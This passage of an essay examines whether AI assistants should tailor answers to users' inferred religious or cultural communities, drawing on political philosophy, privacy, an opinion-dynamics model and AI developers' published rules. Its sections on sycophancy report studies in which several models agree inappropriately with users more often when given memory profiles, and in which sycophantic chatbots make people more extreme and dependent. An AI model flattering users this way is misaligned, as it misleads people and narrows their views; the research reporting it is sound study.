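Defenders of communities have good replies to much of this. *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State* (Spinner-Halev, 2001) argues that Okin's criticism is partly misdirected, because Kymlicka gives immigrant and religious groups only modest rights, such as exemptions from dress rules and money for festivals. Spinner-Halev considers the unfair treatment of daughters at home a problem for liberalism in general, since it can happen in families of every background. He also cites a study of immigrant girls at a California high school. Many felt trapped between their parents' rules and American life, but nearly all expected to be more lenient with their own daughters. He concludes that most immigrant communities change within a generation or two without anyone forcing them to.

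Spinner-Halev's main argument concerns groups that the state oppresses. He distinguishes a mostly Jewish legislature in Israel reforming Jewish family law from the same legislature reforming the family law of the Muslim minority. Individual rights matter in both cases, but he thinks imposing reform on an oppressed group is also an injustice, and that avoiding it is often more important than protecting those rights. Pressure can also backfire. Parekh warns in *Varied Moral World* that a community under constant ridicule may unite against its critics and lose the confidence to change. Bhabha argues in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow* that the liberal campaign Okin represents also obscures a tradition's own history of reform and resistance.

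These are strong reasons for an assistant not to nag. If a Sikh user asks how to tie a turban, a paragraph about Sikhs who cut their hair would be tactless, and if a few American companies sent such paragraphs to millions of believers, the effect would resemble the pressure that Parekh describes. Communities can also reasonably expect an assistant to know their norms and explain them as their members would. But none of this supports presenting a norm as the user's own. Spinner-Halev defends a community's right to keep or change its rules, and he hopes that people will eventually be able to shape their identities as they wish. An assistant can say "Most rabbis in your parents' community would advise against it", which puts no pressure on the community and leaves the user free to disagree.

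### What an assistant can do

The most useful rule is that a user's stated view outranks any inferred one. If a user has said that she doesn't mind paying interest, the assistant should not go back to assuming that she avoids it, however often she mentions Ramadan. The rule should apply only to what the user said. A Catholic who says she uses contraception may still want to know when Lent begins. A newer statement should also replace an older one, because people change their minds.

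Models don't reliably follow this rule on their own. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiments, cues often outweighed a stated identity, and in Elbadry and colleagues' finance study, users in the Gulf who said they had no religion still got more Islamic answers. A developer could help by having the assistant's memory record whether the user stated each detail or the model guessed it, and whom the detail concerns. *PersonaMem-v2* describes a model trained to keep its whole memory of a user in a short text, with which it chose the right answer 55.2% of the time. People can read and correct this text, so a user who found "probably observant" in it could delete the phrase.

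A stated view isn't always sincere. The 19-year-old on the family laptop may write that he looks forward to meeting the matchmaker even if he doesn't. The assistant should still take him at his word, because otherwise it would have to look for secret dissent in everyone. But it can include the facts a hidden dissenter would need in its ordinary answers. It could tell anyone who asks about an arranged match that either person may decline, and tell anyone who mentions pressure where to get confidential help.

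When a user hasn't stated a view, the assistant can describe the disagreement within the tradition. On the mortgage, it might say that most scholars of Islamic law forbid interest, that a European council has allowed it for a family home when there is no alternative, and that some Muslims take out ordinary loans anyway. An observant user still learns the majority rule, and a user who rejects it doesn't have to argue with the assistant first. The description has to reflect how widely each view is held. If three scholars out of a hundred accept a reformer's reading, calling the question "debated" without further detail would mislead the user and be unfair to the other 97. Merchant wants his Shia assistant, hyder.ai, to mark disagreements among scholars in this way.

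The assistant should be more cautious on the shared laptop, because even a correct guess can cause harm there. Suppose that showing a correct guess is worth 1 to the user, that there is a 2% chance of a relative seeing it, and that the harm would then be 200. The expected value is 1 − 0.02 × 200 = −3, and a more accurate model wouldn't improve it. The guess can also appear outside the answer, such as in the title of a saved chat or a suggested question on the home screen. If the assistant has wished the family a blessed Ramadan for two years and stops after one late-night conversation about doubt, somebody may wonder why. The assistant can avoid this risk by never giving the greeting unprompted.

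A memory that the user can read makes this problem worse, because a parent who picks up the laptop can read it too. The safest course is to store no guesses about the user's beliefs, and to store what the user says about them only if the user asks. The 19-year-old could then get help with the matchmaker in a single chat and delete it, and the assistant would have no record of it to mention later in front of family.

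## Whether tailored norms create echo chambers

An assistant with a memory can build on its earlier guesses about a user's beliefs instead of starting afresh in every chat, and its answers can influence what the user writes next. Over months, this could leave people hearing little besides their own community's views. Many people would call that an echo chamber, but the term covers two different problems.

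### Unheard views and distrusted ones

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes an epistemic bubble as a group whose members don't hear other views, and an echo chamber as a group whose members may hear them but have learned to distrust any outsider who holds them. Nguyen argues that exposure to evidence can break a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber, because its members already expect outsiders to mislead them.

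Tailoring is more likely to create a bubble than an echo chamber. In Cardiff University's *Am I in an echo chamber?*, Nguyen gives search results that secretly fit a person's worldview as an example of a bubble. An assistant that tells a Muslim user only about interest-free finance creates a small bubble around home loans, and the user can leave it by talking to a bank or a neighbor. To create an echo chamber, the assistant would also have to undermine the user's trust in the bank and the neighbor, for instance by warning that people outside the faith give dishonest advice about money. Few developers would want that, but an assistant that retrieves its norms from a community's own texts could pick up such warnings along with the rules.

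### How a guess can confirm itself

An assistant's answer can prompt messages that seem to confirm its guess about the user's community. Suppose it explains murabaha to the user who mentioned Ramadan, and the user asks how the bank sets its mark-up. The assistant's memory now contains a question about Islamic finance, which could look like evidence that the user is Muslim even though the assistant's own answer prompted it.

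The question about the mark-up is weaker evidence that the user avoids interest than an unprompted question would be, because the assistant had just explained murabaha. In the earlier example, the chance that the user avoids interest was 54%. Suppose that people who avoid interest are ten times as likely as others to bring up murabaha on their own. An assistant that treated the question as unprompted would raise its estimate to 92%. But if 60% of people who avoid interest ask a follow-up question after such an explanation, and 30% of everyone else does, the estimate should rise only to 70%. With the original values, tailoring was worthwhile only above 80%, so an assistant that ignored the effect of its own explanation would tailor its answers when it shouldn't.

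An assistant's guess about a user's values can also become true because the assistant acts on it. A user with no settled view on paying or earning interest might read several answers that treat it as a drawback and begin to avoid it. Anyone who checked the guess a year later would find it correct.

United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of a related loop, in which a user proposes a hunch, the chatbot agrees, and the user returns with a bolder version. Even a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence can become confident in something false. While that chatbot agrees with whatever the user proposes, community tailoring pulls the user toward a group's norms, so it may mainly affect people who differ from their group.

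### A simple model of opinion

The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. Place each person's view of interest on a scale from 0 (always wrong) to 100 (always fine). In each round, a user reads an answer and moves a fraction *a* of the way toward it:

new view = old view + a × (answer − old view)

If the assistant gives everyone in a community that community's average view, the average stays the same, because the movements up and down cancel out. But each person's distance from the average shrinks by the factor 1 − a. With a = 0.05, the share of the distance left after 20 rounds is:

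0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36

The table applies this to two communities of equal size and to one dissenter in the first. It compares community answers with a general default, which gives everyone the overall average, and with answers that match each person's own view.

| | First community's average | Second community's average | Dissenter in the first community |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 70 | 50 |
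| After 20 community answers | 30 | 70 | 37 |
| After 20 answers from a general default | 43 | 57 | 50 |
| After 20 individually matched answers | 30 | 70 | 50 |

The general default reduces disagreement within each community just as fast as the community answers do. In both cases, the dissenter starts 20 points from the community's average and ends about 7 points from it. Community answers move the dissenter toward the community, while the general default moves the community toward the dissenter. Community tailoring reduces only the disagreement within communities and does not change the gap between them.

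Tailoring answers to a user's inferred community makes stereotypes more accurate. Suppose half of the variance in people's views initially comes from differences between communities and half from differences within them. After 20 answers tailored to their communities, 89% comes from differences between communities. A person's community then predicts their view much better than before, partly because the assistant acted on the prediction.

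These results depend on strong assumptions. The model reduces a moral view to one number and assumes that everyone moves toward the assistant's answer at the same rate and that people don't influence each other. It also assumes that the assistant always identifies the right community and knows its average view. If relatives, sermons and private reflection also pull people back toward their original views, by the same fraction per round as the assistant's pull, about half of the original variety survives however many rounds follow. If the assistant exaggerates the difference between the communities by placing their averages at 20 and 80, the actual averages drift apart to about 24 and 76. Individually matched answers preserve variety only if they reflect people's views exactly, because an answer that overstates a user's view would push the user toward a more extreme one.

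A more elaborate model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) concerns how people write. In this model, writers kept more of their variety in the long run when their language models gave more weight to each writer's feedback. But the personalized language models all started from the same base, so they first pulled every writer toward the same point, and the writers drifted back only later.

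### Five days of personalized advice

The model does not establish how large *a* is, or whether people follow advice more readily when it is personalized. *Tailored to you*, the Google DeepMind study of two versions of memory, offers some evidence. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the version with conversation summaries, the one with a survey portrait, or a control model with no personal information. Participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing a set topic, such as their boundaries with someone in their life.

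The table shows differences from the control group in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| Outcome | Conversation summaries | Survey portrait |
|---|---|---|
| Found the model personalized | 0.67* | 0.79* |
| Felt close to the model, on average | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Willing to take its advice, after the first day | −0.35* | −0.41* |
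| Accepted its impossible suggestions in a test | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Accepted its plausible suggestions in the test | 0.17* | 0.10 |
| Thought it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots, after the study | −0.23* | −0.16* |

Participants noticed the personalization, but it didn't make them feel closer to the model, and at first it made them less willing to take its advice. The summary group had no earlier conversations to summarize on the first day, so the drop may have come from the instructions to personalize rather than from personal information. Willingness rose over the five days in every group, and fastest in the survey group. The significant differences in responses to advice came from exploratory analyses that weren't corrected for multiple tests, so they are less certain than the null result on closeness.

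The number of personal details participants revealed rose faster in the group with conversation summaries than in the control group, although the summary group didn't describe its conversations as more intimate. A model with memory may therefore collect more cues without users noticing. Both groups also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while the survey group did not. This drop occurred without any personalization, so repeated chatbot use alone may narrow the range of people someone consults.

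In their study, Akbulut and colleagues did not test the central step of the loop. They told the models to use what participants had stated and not to speculate further, so no model acted on an inferred community. They also didn't measure whether anyone's moral views changed.

### Whether profiles make models agree more

The best evidence from real chat histories comes from Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as too agreeable if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, or with a short memory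 profile drawn from those conversations. The last two columns show changes in percentage points.

| Model | Too agreeable with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

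The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which may have mattered more than their contents. Llama also became 15 points more agreeable after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, didn't change significantly with either kind of personal context, so the effect isn't inevitable.

A second test is closer to community tailoring. The students rated how well two models' explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Giving the models the students' past conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations moved toward the student's views by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

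Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found something similar in a much larger test at Meta. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get models to agree with particular invented users, and counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

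Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. Users who are less inclined to look for objections may therefore also hear fewer of them from the models. The users were synthetic and the messages were designed to elicit inappropriate agreement, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

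Sycophancy doesn't seem to depend on one unusual kind of user. In their study of the hidden costs of personalization, Wang and colleagues looked at the questions on which user profiles had led to sycophancy. At least three-quarters of the profiles led to it on 58% of these questions, and a quarter or fewer did on only about 6%.

A model's knowledge of a user may also matter less than the developer's instructions for using it. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated group discussions and found that giving the model a user profile had no meaningful effect on opinions by itself. When the model also had an instruction to agree or disagree, the profile had more influence than any other factor tested. The simulated groups of like-minded people tended to drift toward extreme positions, and a neutral model moderated them more than it moderated mixed groups.

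### Whether chatbots polarize or moderate

A model that agrees too much doesn't necessarily make its users more extreme. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how much money to share with a stranger and which public policies to support. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot before making the final decision.

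The chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The effect was similar for moral and non-moral decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot supplied enough new information to outweigh its sycophancy, and participants became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. When the researchers made the chatbot much more sycophantic, the moderating effect disappeared, but people didn't become more polarized than those who hadn't talked to a chatbot.

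This is the strongest evidence against assuming that agreeable assistants drive people apart. But the chatbot had no memory or profile, and each decision took minutes. A community norm that shapes a hundred answers over two years could have a different effect.

Experiments with deliberately sycophantic chatbots give more reason to worry. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. However, Conlon and Schwardmann note that the same research found no effect from standard models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports experiments in which a single sycophantic exchange left people more convinced they were right in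 a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. These experiments compared the sycophantic chatbot with a less agreeable one, so they don't show whether people would have done better with no chatbot.

Participants in the political experiments also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, which is closer to Nguyen's echo chamber. Users who grow accustomed to an assistant that shares their community's outlook may come to distrust other sources without anyone telling them to.

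Adding opposing views may not be enough to prevent echo chambers. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants trusted an opposing chatbot less than other chatbots, though it changed their opinions more. In conversations from *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), moderates seemed easier to persuade, while some people with extreme views seemed to become more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed.

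It may help if the disagreement comes from inside the group. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested a chatbot that was given a party identity and either disagreed with members of its own party or agreed with members of the other. Challenging people's expectations in this way reduced polarization. An assistant that tells a Muslim user about Muslim scholars who allow some mortgages does something similar, without pretending to be Muslim.

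Evidence about the chatbots people actually use is more limited. Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that all the major chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) called the method "at best, questionable". Even if the finding is right, it describes how chatbots behave now, and much heavier tailoring could change that.

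### How much authority users give the assistant

People can more easily disagree with an assistant they see as a search tool than with one they see as a moral authority. Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in two studies for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026). People who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from chatbots more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33.

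The main explanation seems to be that religious people seek moral advice from more sources in general. They were also more likely to call chatbots trusted moral authorities, but in the second study this link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for age, education, income, social status and politics. The surveys can't show that religion causes any of this. Each study included only four Muslims, so the results mostly concern Christians and people with no religion.

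Someone who asks a chatbot, a pastor and two friends for moral advice isn't limited to the chatbot's views. But if the pastor and the friends all belong to the same church, the chatbot may be the only one of the four that could offer an outside view, and tailoring its answers to the church's norms would remove that view.

Other surveys also show mixed feelings about AI's authority. According to Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), 83% of practicing Christians in the US worry that AI will misinterpret scripture. Still, 34% said AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's, while 60% disagreed. Barna did the research with the church technology company Gloo, according to Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth*. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) studied 6,896 people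 in 12 countries and found that they generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI but still shifted their judgments toward the AI's advice. In the opinion model, *a* can be above zero even for users who say they don't trust the assistant.

Some believers don't want an assistant that shares their outlook. Dennis Petri, who directs the International Institute for Religious Freedom, turned down an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot. In *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* (Christian Daily International, July 2026), he compares that project to Gloo's chatbot, which he says adjusts its spiritual answers to what users already believe. He calls both "a machine built to tell you what you already think". He shares some conservative views and thinks they deserve a hearing, but he wants tools that help him discover when he is wrong, which he associates with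 education and Christian discipleship.

Petri's objection applies best to answers that match the individual user's views. A community's norms can contradict what a user thinks. For example, an assistant that followed Church teaching would tell a Catholic who uses contraception that doing so is wrong. Community tailoring can therefore correct a user, but only toward the community's position, so it can't help users find out that their community is wrong.

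### Whether a general default makes communities alike

Defenders of tailoring can reply that a general default is worse because it slowly makes every community the same. David Wingate, who led the study of how seldom models mention religion, said in The Economist's *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* that faith will weaken if companies assume secular defaults. The opinion model supports this worry, since the gap between the two communities fell from 40 points to 14 after 20 answers from the general default.

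*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites research in which prolonged use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. Readers may encounter fewer distinct positions as a result, even if the writers haven't given up their views. The paper also warns that personalization can create filter bubbles, and recommends combining it with explicit protections for diversity. Kirk and colleagues also argue for limits on personalization.

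The reply is convincing against a default that gives everyone the same verdict. If the assistant tells every user to take the cheapest loan, religious objections to interest will probably lose some influence, even if nobody has answered them. But a general default can also set out several positions and the reasons for each. Users then have no single position to move toward, and two people who read the same answer may end up further apart because they find different reasons convincing. This might preserve more variety than either kind of average, but finding out would take a study much longer than five days.

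Some convergence is also harmless. If a conventional borrower and a murabaha customer both learn that their contracts contain harsh penalties for late payment, their views of those contracts may converge because both are better informed. Communities have other ways to pass on their norms, including families, schools and places of worship. If these pull people back as strongly as the assistant pulls them away, the gap in the model settles at 20 points instead of disappearing.

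## Who sets the limits on tailoring

If a developer wants its assistant to set out several positions whatever community the user seems to belong to, it has to write that into the rules it trains the model on. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both contain such rules. Both documents leave some choices to businesses and users, and the law restricts what developers, businesses and users may do.

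### Which defaults a guess can change

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. The examples in the table are adapted to this topic.

| Level | Who or what can change the instruction | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody in the conversation | Don't help with mortgage fraud |
| System | OpenAI | Take extra care with users under 18 |
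| Developer | The business building on the model | Discuss only this Islamic bank's products |
| User | A user or business, by explicit instruction | Approach contested questions objectively |
| Guideline | The same people, or the context alone | Don't swear |

The last two levels matter most for tailoring. Contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history can override a guideline. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies, even though the user never mentioned swearing. A user-level default stays in place until somebody explicitly changes it. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. This gives models a good deal of freedom to adapt to users based on guesses about them.

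Moral perspective is more protected from tailoring than style is. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults in the October 29, 2026 version of the Model Spec. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

For the user who mentioned Ramadan and then asked about a mortgage, this allows the model to change its greeting or vocabulary, but not to argue from the premise that interest is wrong. If the user writes "Answer according to Islamic law", the model can do so.

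The rule leaves a gap, though, because OpenAI also wants models to look beyond the literal wording of a request and use context to work out what the user means. A model could treat the Ramadan remark as evidence that "Should I take out a mortgage?" means "Should I take out a mortgage that my religion allows?" It would then give the interest-free answer without seeming to override any default. The levels of authority restrict which instructions a model can override based on a guess about the user, but they do much less to restrict how it uses that guess to interpret a question.

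For unclear requests, the October 2025 text recommends, among other things, an answer that works under several readings. For example, the question "Is the tooth fairy real?" could come from a curious adult or from a parent with a child listening. OpenAI's preferred answer explains that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't, which suits both. General mortgage advice that mentions interest-free finance also suits both an observant Muslim and a teacher who needs to move an exam.

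When the model has no other information, it should assume that users have goals similar to those of an "average, reasonable human being". This assumption is easy to apply to someone who pastes in an error message and wants it fixed. In the mortgage example, it has the same problem as Altman's average of humanity, because a reasonable person may or may not object to interest.

### The clause on personalization

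OpenAI also limits personalization directly. It says that customization, personalization and localization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products should never override a principle above the guideline level, except when localization is needed to comply with the law. OpenAI lists this rule among the "red-line principles" at the front of the document.

Read literally, the clause seems to conflict with the levels of authority, since users can override a user-level default and might do so through a setting that OpenAI calls customization. The clause is probably best read as restricting only what the product does on its own, so that an explicit instruction from the user still applies wherever the user writes it. A user who writes "I never pay interest, so leave those loans out" could then override the objective default, but a memory entry such as "probably Muslim" could not.

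The clause still appears to be in force, based on *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post that compares the new version with the old one. Mowshowitz found no change in the red-line principles or in the difference between user-level principles and guidelines.

OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow its principles but doesn't require it, because the principles may not make sense for every product. An Islamic bank, for example, has good reason to want an assistant that never recommends an ordinary mortgage. But another company could use the same freedom to build a general-purpose chatbot that guesses its users' religions. OpenAI says people can always turn to its own products for a transparent experience, but users would first have to find out that the other chatbot was tailoring its answers.

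### New rules on memory and context

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the spec was revised in October 2026 because models increasingly face situations their instructions don't cover, so they need to understand people's intentions and values. This makes guesses about users more important, and the revision includes a new section on how models should handle those guesses.

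KIberblick quotes the principle that a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit of using context against the risk that the information is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the people who will read the answer. A request made in one situation shouldn't become a permanent preference unless the user says so. The model should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level.

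These rules would prevent several of the mistakes described earlier. A daughter who has the assistant translate her mother's messages to an imam has told it nothing about her own faith. If a user asks how a bank sets its mark-up in a murabaha purchase, the assistant shouldn't treat that question as a preference for Islamic finance. If the same user later asks for the cheapest conventional loan, the assistant should follow that request over anything it has guessed about them.

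Under the new rules, the model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. A mortgage that depends on the user's religion meets all three conditions, so the model shouldn't silently leave out conventional loans because the user mentioned Ramadan. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants assumptions drawn from memory to be visible and easy to change, so that personalization doesn't steer people's choices without their noticing.

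That may be hard to combine with another part of the section. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should work information about the user into its answers silently or naturally when possible. For a vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas, a list of meatless dishes is better than one that opens by explaining where the model learned about the diet, and the user will notice the lack of meat anyway. Someone who asks about home loans may not notice that a type of loan is missing, and is worse off if the model also tailors that answer silently.

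The new version also has an example about honoring a user's earlier wish. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) describes a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a chocolate lava cake. Ordering it at once ignores the earlier request, and refusing takes that request too far. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding.

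A user might say that they want to avoid interest, then a year later ask for help with an ordinary mortgage. The assistant can respect both statements by asking, "Are you making an exception for the house?" But this depends on the user having actually said that they wanted to avoid interest. If the assistant asks the same question because the user has an Arabic name, it is holding them to a commitment they never stated.

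Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake is fairly easy because the user has stated a preference, and the model only has to decide how much it still counts. The Ramadan remark is harder because the user hasn't stated one. The nearest guidance is a passage Mowshowitz quotes, in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may raise considerations the user could find important, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has made. In the mortgage case, this rules out "You'll need a loan without interest" and allows "Some buyers avoid interest for religious or ethical reasons, and some banks offer alternatives."

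KIberblick suggests checking whether a model follows the rules by asking it why it personalized an answer, since the Spec requires a complete and correct explanation. That would be a weak check if current models report implicit cues as rarely as those in Kantharuban and colleagues' study did. Comparing answers with and without the memory would be more informative, but few users will do that before a decision such as applying for a mortgage.

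### Whose social norms

Under the October 2026 version, models should also follow the social and professional norms of the setting they work in. A setting is different from an identity, so this need not bring in the norms of a user's inferred community. If a user asks for help with a letter of condolence to a Jewish family, the relevant customs are the family's, whatever the user believes. The user has also told the model that the family is Jewish.

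Home finance has professional norms too, and a good adviser asks what the client wants before recommending a product. A model following that norm would ask the user about paying interest and wouldn't need to guess their religion. According to 日本時事新聞, the model should also briefly explain the main trade-offs when several approaches fit the norms and the user would probably want to compare them. That comes close to recommending that the model give general advice and include interest-free finance as one option.

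OpenAI places the new principle under the value of care, which covers everyone the work affects as well as the user. For the accountant in Rotterdam, that includes the spouse who will also owe the money. The rules are stricter when the model acts than when it advises. If a side effect would burden the user much more than the request naturally implies, the model needs explicit and specific permission. An agent told to "sort out the mortgage application" shouldn't pick a more expensive interest-free product just because it found messages from a mosque in the user's email.

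### Pluralism in Claude's constitution

Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment than on levels of authority. Under the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic sets the outer bounds, businesses adjust Claude's defaults within them, and users adjust what the businesses leave open. But most of the document explains what Anthropic wants Claude to care about and why, leaving Claude to decide how to apply this.

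The passage on even-handedness, one of two that bear on community norms, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people on opposite sides of deep moral and political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral words and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. This reticence applies when informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly, even if some users don't want to hear it.

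According to the passage on pluralism, Claude should, where feasible, act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, help people on their own terms, and be wary of making the world more uniform. These aims can conflict. When people avoid interest, helping them on their own terms means taking the prohibition seriously, and a default that ignores it would slightly reduce the differences between communities. But the terms are the user's own, and Claude doesn't learn them from a remark about Ramadan. An answer that a wide range of people could accept would again mention both kinds of finance.

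The constitution also distinguishes describing a norm from endorsing it. Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without implying that the teaching is true, as long as the context makes the framework clear. Claude can give this kind of explanation to a user who asks what Islamic law requires, but a user's mention of Ramadan isn't enough to make the framework clear.

Anthropic directly instructs Claude on how to handle one inferred attribute, age. Claude should adjust its answers if it sees signs that a user is a minor, but it shouldn't make unfounded assumptions about age from indirect or inconclusive evidence. The same caution would make sense for religion. Wrongly guessing that a user is a minor at least errs toward protecting children, and there is no comparable reason to risk a wrong guess about someone's religion.

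The two companies' rules lead to much the same mortgage answer, but an outsider could more easily show that ChatGPT had broken its rules than that Claude had. An auditor should be able to answer yes or no to whether ChatGPT let a guess about religion override a user-level principle, while whether Claude was wary enough of flattening the world's diversity is a matter of opinion. But a model that understands the reason for a rule may do better with a cue that no rule covers.

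### What assistants may remember about religion

Rules for memory determine which guesses about a user persist between conversations. When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, it said it was steering the model away from proactively remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless users asked it to. In January 2026, Google introduced a similar limit for Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on services such as Gmail and Google Photos. Google said Gemini would avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health, but would discuss such data if the user raised it.

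Both companies chose health as their example. Most people would also consider religion sensitive, but users can't tell from either example whether the assistant may store "observes Ramadan", which could pass for a fact about someone's schedule. Google's privacy policy is more explicit about advertising and rules out personalizing ads by sensitive categories such as religion. It would be odd for a company to refuse to use someone's religion to choose a bank advertisement but let its assistant use it to recommend the same bank.

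Anthropic put more emphasis on control when it introduced memory for Claude in September 2025. Users can read and edit the summary that Claude keeps, and each project has a separate memory. Someone could discuss doubts about their faith in one project and a mortgage in another, without the first affecting the second. But users have to set this up in advance, when they seldom know which conversations they will want to keep apart.

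A ban on remembering religion also has drawbacks. A Muslim who has explained three times that they want to avoid interest would have to explain it again. Under OpenAI's new rules, users shouldn't have to repeat their preferences and corrections. The best compromise is probably to remember the preference in the user's own terms ("doesn't want loans with interest") and leave out the religion, which may or may not be the reason for it.

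### National versions

So far the assistant has tried to follow the user's values, but governments also want a say in the tailoring. In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a program of partnerships with governments that includes versions of ChatGPT adapted to a country's language and culture.

The personalization clause in the Model Spec also covers these versions. In OpenAI's own consumer products, a national version can change guideline-level matters such as tone and local examples, but it can't replace the objective default with an official view of marriage or interest. For example, a Saudi version could use Saudi house prices and mention local Islamic banks first, but it couldn't tell every user that borrowing at interest is a sin.

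The exception for legal compliance could be very large, because a government that can't persuade OpenAI to change a default can pass a law requiring it. OpenAI commits to being transparent when it makes significant changes because of local laws, especially when these could affect fundamental human rights. Users would then know that something is missing, but they still wouldn't have it. A government ministry that builds its own assistant on OpenAI's models counts as a developer, and OpenAI only encourages developers to follow the clause.

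A user and a government can choose the same norms for an assistant, but the government's choice also binds people who disagree with it. Suppose a person in Riyadh tells an assistant to leave out loans with interest. This limits only their own options, and they can change their mind the next day. If a government requires every assistant in the country to leave out these loans, it also limits the options of Christians, people with no religion and Muslims who see nothing wrong with a mortgage. To get advice that includes these loans, they would need to change the law, evade it or leave the country.

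In Kymlicka's terms, a government seeks an external protection when it asks for good service in a minority language, and imposes an internal restriction when it asks for answers that uphold the majority's morality. Democratic approval gives such requests some legitimacy, because a legislature can reasonably decide how banks must describe their loans. But a majority has no more right than a chatbot to decide whether a particular citizen thinks interest is wrong. The people who most need an assistant that doesn't assume they share local norms are often those who would get in trouble for saying they don't.

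### Asking the public

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's goal as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". OpenAI had already tried one way of letting people shape it, a consultation with more than 1,000 people around the world, and published the results in August 2025. Participants ranked possible answers to questions on contested subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with the Spec, found that the two mostly agreed, and revised some passages where they didn't.

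Rankings from 1,000 participants are better evidence than a company's impression of what its users want, but 1,000 people can't represent the world's communities. If 5% of them were Muslim, 50 people would represent some two billion, who disagree among themselves about mortgages. Participants who rank answers are also judging what the assistant should tell people in general. An atheist may think that a good answer mentions interest-free finance, while an observant Muslim may think it should be the only option for Muslims and is irrelevant to everyone else. Their rankings don't show whether either would want the assistant to guess a user's religion.

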